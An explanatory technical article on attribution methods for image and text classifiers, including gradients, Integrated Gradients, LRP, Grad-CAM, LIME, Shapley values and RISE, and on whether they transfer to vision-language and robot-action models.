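# Explanation methods for image and text classifiers, and how far they transfer to models that converse, navigate and act

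## What a classifier explanation is, and what transfer would require

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. It might label a photograph "cup" or "bowl", or a restaurant review "positive" or "negative". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and people can't tell why a photograph got its label by reading the millions of learned numbers inside one. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have therefore built methods that mark the pixels or words that led to the label. They now apply the same methods to models that hold conversations, follow route directions and move robot arms. How much the methods explain about these models depends on what the methods assume about the task.

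### Scores and attributions

An image classifier has two stages, written ŷ = g(f(x)) in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The feature extractor f turns the image x into a compact numerical description, and the classifier head g turns that description into a prediction ŷ. The head first computes a number for each category, called the class score, and the label is the category with the highest score. The network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) had 1,000 categories, so it produced 1,000 scores for every photograph.

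A last step usually converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of them all, so the probability of "cup" also depends on the other scores. If "cup" and "bowl" are the only categories and both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. If the score for "bowl" falls to 0, the probability of "cup" rises to 88%, although the score for "cup" has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score when they generated images typical of a class. Every explanation of this kind begins with the choice of a single number to explain, called the target score, and even a classifier has more than one candidate.

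An attribution gives each part of a classifier's input, whether a pixel, an image patch or a word, a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's score. An attribution drawn over an image as a heat map is called a saliency map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution using a function F that takes n numbers and returns one, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and a second input x′ for comparison. The attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to x′.

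Blaming a cause for an outcome means comparing that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The second input, x′, represents the case where the cause is absent. The literature often calls it a baseline, though "reference input" is a plainer name. It is typically a black image for photographs and a blank for text.

Suppose a review classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for the sentence "the soup was cold" and 0.1 for blank text. An attribution might divide the difference of 0.8 into 0.6 for "cold", 0.15 for "soup" and 0.05 for the other two words together. Sundararajan and colleagues require the contributions to add up to exactly that difference, but not every attribution method satisfies this requirement.

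More than one division can satisfy the rule. Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, so the contributions must add up to 1. The gradient-based method of Sundararajan and colleagues gives all of it to the first number, because that is the smaller one. The Shapley value, which averages a part's marginal contribution over every order in which the parts could be added, gives half to each. Both divisions add up correctly, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one is somewhat subjective. So "due to" has no single meaning even for a function of two variables, and a saliency map depends on how its method defines contribution.

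An attribution is a local explanation because it covers one input, whereas a global explanation would cover the model's decision logic as a whole. Most attribution methods are also post-hoc, meaning that they analyse a finished model without changing it. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model's output depends on, which is different from its plausibility, or how reasonable it looks to a person. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which their method also marked pixels on the leaf. Butterflies often sit on leaves, so the classifier may well have learned that association. If it did, the map is faithful, even though a viewer may take the marked leaf for an error of the method.

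### From labels to actions

Modern networks receive words and images in similar form. The model's software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learned to associate with it. It cuts images into square patches and gives each patch an embedding too. The network then processes all the embeddings as one sequence. Because its operations are all arithmetic, one can calculate how fast an output would change if one of the input numbers changed very slightly. This rate is called a gradient. Training neural networks relies on gradients, so software for computing them is readily available.

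A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and generates text one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. A policy is a model that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. A vision-language-action model (VLA) combines the two: it is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) separates these types by their outputs. A network that predicts how objects will move and a network that moves a robot may use the same generative methods for different tasks.

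Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is a task that several kinds of models attempt. An agent receives a route description in ordinary language and has to reach the goal using its camera. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (2021) defines a solution as a sequence of actions, such as turning left or moving forward, that ends when the agent chooses to stop. Some versions of the task replace these discrete steps with continuous motion. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced Room-to-Room, the first benchmark set in real buildings, along with a simulator built from photographs of interiors.

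*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) gives the usual formal statement for robot arms. At time t the policy receives oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ], where Iₜ is the images from one or more cameras, ℓₜ is the instruction, and qₜ is the robot's sensing of its own body, such as joint angles and gripper opening. It returns Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁], an action chunk of H consecutive movements that the robot carries out before it calls the model again. Most navigation models still predict one step at a time.

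For example, a robot arm has a front camera that shows the table and a wrist camera that shows whatever is in front of the gripper. Someone tells it to "put the red cup on the plate". The policy controlling the arm receives the two pictures, the seven words and the current joint positions, and returns a short run of movements, perhaps a few centimetres to the left and slightly down. The arm moves, both pictures change, and the policy runs again until the cup is on the plate or the attempt fails. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) study a policy with the same four inputs on 30 simulated manipulation tasks, so the example is close to what researchers use.

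The owner of such a robot could ask why the gripper went left at a particular moment, why it reached for the blue cup, or why the attempt failed after the robot had already lifted the correct cup. Only the first question has the form that a classifier explanation answers directly, which is why one input produced one output.

### How the question reached robotics

Weber and Wermter (2020), in *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability*, raised the problem for robots that use neural networks. They observed that most work in explainable AI concerned image classifiers, and that many of the field's methods did not suit a humanoid robot. Their robot, NICO, was a research platform at the University of Hamburg with two cameras, microphones, touch sensors in its hands, a loudspeaker, and arms that could gesture.

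They began with a case in which a classifier method helps. A person asks the robot NICO for one of several objects on a table. NICO's image classifier can name the objects but was not trained to locate them. Grad-CAM, a method that derives a heat map from gradients, marks the region of the picture that led to the label "apple". Applying a threshold to the heat map produces an outline, and a box around the outline gives the robot a location to reach for.

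Now suppose that NICO grasps the wrong object. It may have misunderstood the command or misrecognised the object. If it misunderstood the command, an attribution over the command is useful, because NICO can tell its partner which words weighed most. If it misrecognised the object, the attribution is over pixels. A single pixel means nothing to a person, a neighbourhood of pixels is ambiguous, and a robot that communicates by speech and gesture has no good way to convey a heat map. Weber and Wermter added that people who work beside a robot use its explanations to predict what it will do next, but a local explanation, whether over words or pixels, doesn't guarantee that the robot will decide similarly in a similar situation. They recommended explanations made of rules and relations, which a robot can put into sentences.

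The paper makes an argument and illustrates it, but reports no trial with users. Its objections mostly concern the audience. Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) took this theme further in *What's on Your Mind, NICO?*, noting that most existing methods are tools for experts, whereas people who meet a robot are frequently not experts. Whether a heat map correctly explains the robot's behaviour is a separate question, and the apple example shows why it was less pressing in 2020. The map there explains the score of a classifier, which is one component of the robot. Other components select the reaching action and steer the arm, and the map does not explain them. A VLA has no separate apple classifier. One model turns pictures and words into movement, so an attribution has to explain the movement itself.

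### The case for transfer

There is good reason to think that attribution methods should transfer to policies. An attribution is defined for a function, an input and a reference input. The function's output need not be a category score, so the definition also covers a policy, which is a function from inputs to outputs. Methods that alter the input and record the effect require only that the model can be run again. Gradient-based methods require a network whose operations allow gradients to be computed, as those of neural network policies generally do.

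Developers make a VLA by adapting a VLM to produce actions, so the two share much of their network. They also take the same form of input, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, write as a row of image-patch embeddings followed by a row of instruction tokens. Some policies, including RT-2, the first VLA, and the later OpenVLA, are literally classifiers. They divide the range of each component of a movement into bins and treat each bin as a token, so they move the gripper by scoring every item on a fixed list and choosing from it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) suggests that findings from language and vision research might carry over to the shared part of the network, but notes that many VLAs add a separate action module, which generates its output by other means.

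People also have a practical reason to want these methods to transfer. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark results fail after small changes to the scene. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with policies that rely on features such as the texture of the wall or a reflection on the table. Such a policy would fail in this way, and a map of what its movements depend on could expose the fault before the robot leaves the laboratory.

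All this establishes that one can compute a map for the robot with the cup. The map may still be unfaithful to the policy. It may also be faithful and beside the point, as when it correctly traces a two-centimetre movement to the edge of the table while the owner wants to know about the blue cup. For the result to explain the robot's behaviour, several conditions have to hold:

- One number stands for the decision. A classifier supplies it in the form of a class score. The robot's output is a run of movements with several components each, and someone has to decide whether the target is the distance to the left, the closing of the gripper or some summary of the whole.

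- Parts of the input can be absent without producing an input that the model never meets. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a classifier's score may drop after a change to some pixels merely because the network saw nothing like the altered picture in training. For the robot the altered input might be a front view with a grey square in place of the cup.

- Contributions from different modalities, that is, different kinds of input such as pictures, words and joint positions, are comparable and roughly add up. To remove a camera picture Kim and Park substitute an average image, and to remove the instruction they substitute an empty string, which may be a milder or a harsher loss. There may also be an interaction, a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate ones: the word "red" could matter only when the picture contains a second cup.

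- The evidence lies in the present input. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) points out that when an agent follows a route, the evidence for its current action may be spread over earlier and current views. A heat map over the latest picture has no place for a doorway that the agent passed ten steps ago.

- The output does not alter later inputs. A photograph stays the same whatever label it receives, whereas the robot works in a closed loop, in which each movement changes what the cameras show next. A small change to one picture can therefore lead to a different series of pictures.

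- Someone can tell a right map from a wrong one. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of separated the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the model or from side effects of altering the data. With a photograph labelled "cup" a viewer at least expects the evidence to lie somewhere near the cup, and it is less clear what anyone should expect for a wrist that turns by four degrees.

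## Gradient methods

The simplest attribution for a neural network is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Backpropagation computes this gradient by working back from the score through the layers, combining the slopes of their operations. Engineers also use backpropagation to adjust the network's weights during training, but for an explanation the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels.

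### The slope of a score

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, whose score is S(I) = w·I + b. Each pixel of the image I has its own weight in w, and b is a constant. The size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters, and the weights are the same for every image. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, with weights equal to the gradient of the score at that image. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute gradient of the three as the pixel's saliency. Computing the whole saliency map takes one backward pass through the network.

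Suppose the gradient of the "cup" score with respect to one pixel's brightness is 0.02. If the pixel becomes one unit brighter and nothing else changes, the score rises by about 0.02. This approximation holds only for small changes, so the gradient does not predict what happens if someone paints the pixel black or covers the cup. The gradient also does not measure how much of the current score is due to the pixel.

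The sign of a pixel's gradient can depend on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background, so a positive gradient does not necessarily mean that the pixel supports the label. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a dark ball on a bright background. The gradient over the ball is negative, because brightening the ball would make it stand out less, while a white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient. They got clearer maps for ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, by ignoring the sign. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset. They also capped the largest values, because a few pixels have such high gradients that the rest of the map would otherwise look black.

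Gradients tend to be largest on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps as the starting point for outlining objects and entered the resulting boxes in a localisation contest. With five guesses allowed per image, the boxes were wrong for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The winner had trained on object locations, whereas Simonyan's network had learned only from image labels. This is a respectable result for locating objects but weak evidence of faithfulness, since a classifier may also rely on the background.

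### Averaging over noisy copies

Plain gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the picture that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations: the scattered pixels might affect the network's decision, or the gradient at a single point might be a poor measure of importance. They found support for the second by gradually changing a photograph by a total amount too small to see. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel fluctuated sharply.

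Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map M for every copy and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

Here εₖ is the noise in copy k. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well for most photographs, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The result is an average slope over a neighbourhood of the image.

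Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found that SmoothGrad gave consistently more coherent maps than plain gradients did. By "coherent" they meant that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, which is a test of plausibility. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth to compare the maps with. The noise that SmoothGrad adds can also push pixel values out of range, for example by subtracting brightness from a pixel that is already almost black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes as much as 12.6% of the remaining speckle to such out-of-range samples.

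### From slope to contribution

A steep slope and a large contribution are different things. For the function y = 5x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 10), the output is five times as sensitive to the first number as to the second. But the first number adds only 0.5 to the output, and the second adds 10. Multiplying each gradient by its input value recovers these contributions exactly:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

This method is called gradient times input. Smilkov and colleagues accept its rationale for linear functions but point out two side effects on images. If 0 encodes black, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0, so a black ball on a white background never shows up in the attribution map. An edge in the photograph can also appear in the map even if the gradients contain no edge.

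Gradient times input can also miss a contribution entirely when the function is not linear. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function equal to f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. The output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, so the input made a difference. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is gradient times input. This problem is called saturation. SmoothGrad does not help unless the noise is large enough to move some of the noisy copies of x below 1.

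Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along the whole way from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For a photograph and a black reference, the computation has the following steps:

1. Make a series of versions of the photograph, from fully black to full brightness.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for each version.
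3. Average the gradients for each pixel.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the pixel's actual value and its reference value.

In the saturation example with reference input 0, the series runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the difference between the input and the reference, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

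Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Anyone can check the accuracy by comparing the sum with the difference between the two scores.

Saturation also occurs in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the score of an ImageNet network along the path from the reference to the photograph. The score climbs early and then flattens, so most of the attribution comes from images still close to the reference. Integrated Gradients therefore accounts for the rise from the reference score to the photograph's score. The plain gradient, not Integrated Gradients, shows which small change to the photograph would alter its score.

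### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms, that is, properties that they think any attribution should have. Three of them matter most here:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this in the saturation example.
- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every input, their attributions must be the same. Gradients satisfy this because the slope of a function does not depend on how someone programmed it.
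- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), as in the soup review.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. A plain gradient has no such interpretation.

The three axioms narrow the choice of method but don't settle it, because attributions computed along any path from the reference to the input satisfy all three. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Other paths can have practical advantages. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) replaced the straight line with a path that brings in the least important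 features first, which produced less noise outside the pot in an example with a flower pot.

A complete attribution can fail to show how the inputs interact. With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns 1/2 to each number for both the product x₁x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, even though changing one number to 0 reduces the product to 0 and only halves the average. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

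### Choosing the reference input

No axiom specifies the reference input, and the attribution can depend heavily on it. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the attribution is 1 from reference 0, 0.5 from reference 0.5, and 0 from reference 1.5. All three are complete, because each equals the function's output at x = 2 minus its output at the reference.

A black reference image, which seems a natural choice for photographs, gives black pixels no attribution, because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the reference. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a photograph of a killer whale in which the animal's black parts receive no attribution. A reference of any other single colour causes the same problem for objects of that colour. The article also gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk and may have learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous.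 If the reference value is 0 and the patient's blood sugar is 0, blood sugar gets no attribution, even though that level would be fatal.

The article compares several alternatives. One is the valid image farthest from the photograph, but this image carries a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy is closer to what people mean by missing detail, but it favours edges and texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when the picture is blurred. Random noise has no fixed colour, though some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance.

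Averaging the attributions over many reference inputs reduces such accidents. A variant called expected gradients draws the references from the training images. The attributions then add up to the image's score minus the average score of the references, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out. They therefore explain why a picture scores higher than a typical one rather than why it scores higher than a black one. Averaging over many references also takes more computation to produce stable attributions.

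Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a score near zero and contains no signal. The second requirement matters because an imperceptibly altered picture of a microscope could score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed against it would partly describe the microscope. A black image and an image of pure noise both meet the requirements but can lead to different maps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* finds no best choice. A map made with Integrated Gradients is therefore hard to interpret unless its maker states the reference.

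### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*). It needs no reference image, and its conservation principle requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the output.

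Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. Let zᵢⱼ be what neuron i contributes to the total zⱼ of neuron j in the next layer. In the basic rule, neuron i receives the following share of neuron j's relevance Rⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

If a neuron has a relevance of 2, and its two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to its total of 2, the inputs receive relevance shares of 3 and −1. Each neuron adds up the shares it gets from the layer above, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels.

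The rule becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9 and a relevance of 1, the shares are 50 and −49. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a small constant ε to the size of the total. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 25 and −24.5, but half the relevance is lost. The other divides relevance among the positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user decide how much weight each group gets. Bach and colleagues describe LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, so two LRP maps of the same network may differ.

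In experiments, the maps for an aeroplane classifier suggested that it treated blue sky as evidence for a plane. A cat classifier responded to fur, and also to wood and plaster with a similar texture. These readings come from individual pictures, but findings like these could lead a developer to test a classifier on pictures of planes without sky.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that LRP with the ε rule is equivalent to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear functions are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Many networks use ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Because of this equivalence, LRP with the ε rule also fails the saturation example, in which min(x, 1) can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0, so the bias of 1 receives all the relevance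 and x gets none.

In LRP, Bach and colleagues allow users to divide the bias's relevance among the inputs, but this can break implementation invariance. For example, the function max(x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0) equals 1 at the input (3, 1). If a single neuron computes it and the inputs split the bias equally, they receive 2.5 and −1.5. If instead one neuron computes max(x₁ − 1, 0) and a second neuron subtracts x₂ from the result, the output is the same for all non-negative inputs, but the attributions become 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients with reference (0, 0) gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection to LRP with a different example. The objection matters in practice because two training runs could arrive at the same function with different weights.

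### Grad-CAM and the need for a grid

Grad-CAM, the method that helped the robot NICO locate an apple, assigns importance to regions of an image rather than single pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map (also called a channel), which is a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM combines these grids into a heat map in two steps.

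First, they compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of feature map Aᵏ and average over the Z cells. The average is the channel's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Then they add up the feature maps, multiplied by their weights, and set negative results to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one channel responds to handles and has a weight of 0.5 for "cup", while another responds to leaves and has a weight of −0.2. A cell where the two channels have values of 3 and 1 scores 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A cell with values of 0 and 2 scores −0.4, which is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other categories. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class.

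Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer as a compromise, because its channels respond to object parts and not just edges, while its cells still correspond to places in the image. The fully connected layers that often follow mix all positions together, so a heat map can't be drawn from them. The last convolutional layer gives only a coarse map. In the VGG network it has 14 × 14 cells, each standing for a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Software stretches this grid to the size of the image, and the smooth blobs that result can suggest more precision than there is. Each channel also has only one weight for the whole image, so Grad-CAM cannot represent a pattern that raises the score in one place and lowers it in another.

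In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights whichever animal the label names. Selvaraju and colleagues contrast this with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass and gives nearly identical maps for both labels. On a standard localisation test, boxes from Grad-CAM were wrong for 56.5% of images when the network had one guess, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. To add detail, they multiply the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The product is sharp and centred on the right animal, but its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which hardly depends on the label.

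### Gradients for words

A word's position in the model's vocabulary is an arbitrary number, with nothing between word 512 and word 513, so a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers therefore compute gradients with respect to the words' embeddings.

For text classifiers, gradient methods yield hundreds of attributions per word, one for each number in the word's embedding, which must be combined to give the word a single score. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the usual choice is to add them up, which preserves completeness. For plain gradients, the score can be the length of the gradient vector (the square root of the sum of squares), which measures overall sensitivity but has no sign. The two summaries can disagree. If a word's embedding has two numbers with attributions of 0.4 and −0.4, the sum is 0 and the length is about 0.57. LRP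 also produces a value for every input number, as *What is relevant in a text document?* describes for text classifiers, so its values must be combined too.

Integrated Gradients has a further difficulty with text, because a point halfway between two word embeddings generally does not correspond to any word, whereas a photograph at half brightness is still a photograph. Most of the path from the reference to the sentence therefore consists of inputs that no text could produce, and the network's gradients there may be a poor guide to how it processes language. Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding as the reference. They admit that it is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

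The method can still suggest hypotheses worth testing. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what type of answer a question requires. The phrase "how many" counted towards a numerical answer, as expected, but the name "charles" counted towards yes or no, which they considered an undesirable correlation. A developer can test for such a correlation by replacing the name with another.

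### What each method requires

| Method | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Effect of a tiny change to the input | A target score that is differentiable with respect to the input |
| Gradient times input | Slope multiplied by the input's value | The same, and a scale on which zero means absence |
| SmoothGrad | Average slope near the input | The same as a plain gradient, and noise that leaves the input realistic |
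| Integrated Gradients | Contribution relative to a reference | The same as a plain gradient, a reference input, and meaningful inputs along the path |
| LRP | Share of the output passed back to each input | Access to every layer, and a propagation rule for each operation |
| Grad-CAM | Evidence for the target in each image region | A target score that is differentiable with respect to a layer laid out as a grid |

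All the gradient methods explain a score rather than a label, because they need an output that changes gradually with the input. As the pixels change, a label stays "cup" and then jumps to "bowl", so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output, including the score for a word in a caption or for an answer to a question.

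It is less clear which layer to use in newer models. Transformers, the networks behind most VLMs, process image patches as a sequence. One can put the patches' internal representations back into a grid, but each may already contain information from other patches, so a highlighted cell does not necessarily mean the evidence was there. Bach and colleagues' LRP rules apply directly to neurons that add up separate contributions, but attention in transformers multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, so LRP needs additional rules for it.

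All six methods also require access to the network's internals, such as its gradients and layers. Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as with many commercial services, cannot use them.

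## Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods remove or alter part of an input, run the model again and compare the outputs, so they also work on models whose internals are inaccessible. However, they require running the model many times and choosing what to put in place of the removed part.

### Removing one part at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier recognises the object itself or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at every position, a method now known as occlusion. The probabilities form a heat map with low values wherever the square covers something the classifier depends on. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the most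 probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so that feature map alone would have given a misleading picture of what the label depended on.

Occlusion takes one model call for the original picture and one for each position of the square. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a square of 64 × 64 pixels in steps of 8 pixels across pictures of 224 × 224. If the square stays inside the picture, it has 21 × 21 = 441 positions. A large square gives a coarse map, but a small one may leave so much of the cup visible that the score hardly changes.

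The equivalent for text is to erase one word at a time, also known as leave-one-out. The importance of word i is the drop in the probability f of the original label y:

gᵢ = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

If the review classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for "the soup was cold" and 0.3 for "the soup was", then "cold" has an importance of 0.6. Scoring every word in an n-word sentence takes n + 1 calls to the classifier. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) also applies this method to phrases, single numbers in a word's embedding and units inside the network. It also looks for cases where erasing something improves the decision. If a wrong label becomes right when a word is erased, that word probably caused the error.

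### The cup in two cameras

Removing one part at a time gives misleading results when two parts carry the same information. Suppose the robot's front camera and wrist camera both show the red cup, and the policy needs only one view to reach for it. Let the target score be 1 if the gripper moves towards the cup and 0 if it does not. The score is 1 with either view or both, and 0 with neither.

Removing either the front or the wrist camera's view leaves the score at 1, so each camera gets an importance of 0. These values correctly describe what happens if one camera fails. They don't explain why the robot reached for the cup, because they assign no importance to either view even though the robot depends entirely on seeing the cup.

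The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, also considers what a part adds when other parts are missing. If the front view comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and the wrist view then adds nothing. If the wrist view comes first, the contributions are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 to each camera. For M parts, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

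Here S runs over every set of parts that does not contain part i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the model's output when only those parts are present. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. For the front camera, the empty set contributes ½ × (1 − 0) and the set containing only the wrist camera contributes ½ × (1 − 1), for a total of 0.5.

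The even split follows from a symmetry property. As *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) explains, two parts receive the same value if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them. The Shapley values would also be 0.5 each if the policy needed both views, perhaps to judge depth, and the score were 1 with both and 0 otherwise. They therefore don't show whether the owner could lose a camera without harm, which is possible only when the views are redundant. Leave-one-out does show this, because it gives each camera 0 when the views are redundant and 1 when both are necessary. An interaction term would also separate the two cases.

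Computing exact Shapley values for M parts requires the model's output for every combination of those parts, which takes 2^M model calls. That is 4 calls for two cameras and 1,024 for ten parts. For a picture cut into 14 × 14 patches it is about 10⁵⁹, so researchers sample the combinations instead.

### Removing many parts at random

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the model near one input with a much simpler model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for any classifier:

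1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
2. Make N altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
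5. Fit a linear function that predicts the model's output from which parts are present, using at most K parts.

The coefficients of the linear function are the attributions. LIME calls the model N times. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a simple text classifier, but about ten minutes for each prediction of the image network Inception.

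In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed a prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. A reader could not have learned this from the accuracy figure, but could see from the explanation that the classifier would fail on posts from elsewhere.

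In the two-camera example, LIME's result depends on the weights in step 4. If all four combinations count equally, the best linear fit gives each camera 0.5. With weights of 1 for the original, 0.5 for each copy with one view missing and 0.1 for the copy with both missing, each camera gets only 0.2. As the last weight approaches zero, so do the attributions, because the one case in which the robot fails then has almost no influence on the fit. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also reports that the choice of weights strongly affects how a linear fit divides up nonlinear effects. The random selection in step 2 adds further uncertainty, since a second run draws different copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

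Ribeiro and colleagues name two other limits. Superpixels cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear function that describes it faithfully. Users can at least check how well the linear function predicts the model's outputs on the altered copies.

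RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, skips the linear fit. It multiplies the picture x by random masks that dim some regions to black, and averages the results:

s(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · p)) × Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) × Mₖ(λ)

Mask Mₖ has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel λ, p is the average value of the masks, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the partly dimmed pixels, a pixel's score is the model's average output over the masks that leave it visible. To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues switch the cells of a 7 × 7 grid on or off at random, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the picture and shift it by a random distance. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Masking each pixel independently would require far more, and it could change the output through fine patterns unrelated to the object. When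 a classifier detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, RISE traced the "cow" score to the only black sheep.

RISE scores do not divide the output among the parts. If each camera is present half the time, both cameras score 1, because the robot reaches for the cup whenever either view is available. A part that makes no difference scores the overall average, which is 0.75 here. Scores are therefore meaningful only when compared between parts, and a heat map with its colours stretched to the full range hides this.

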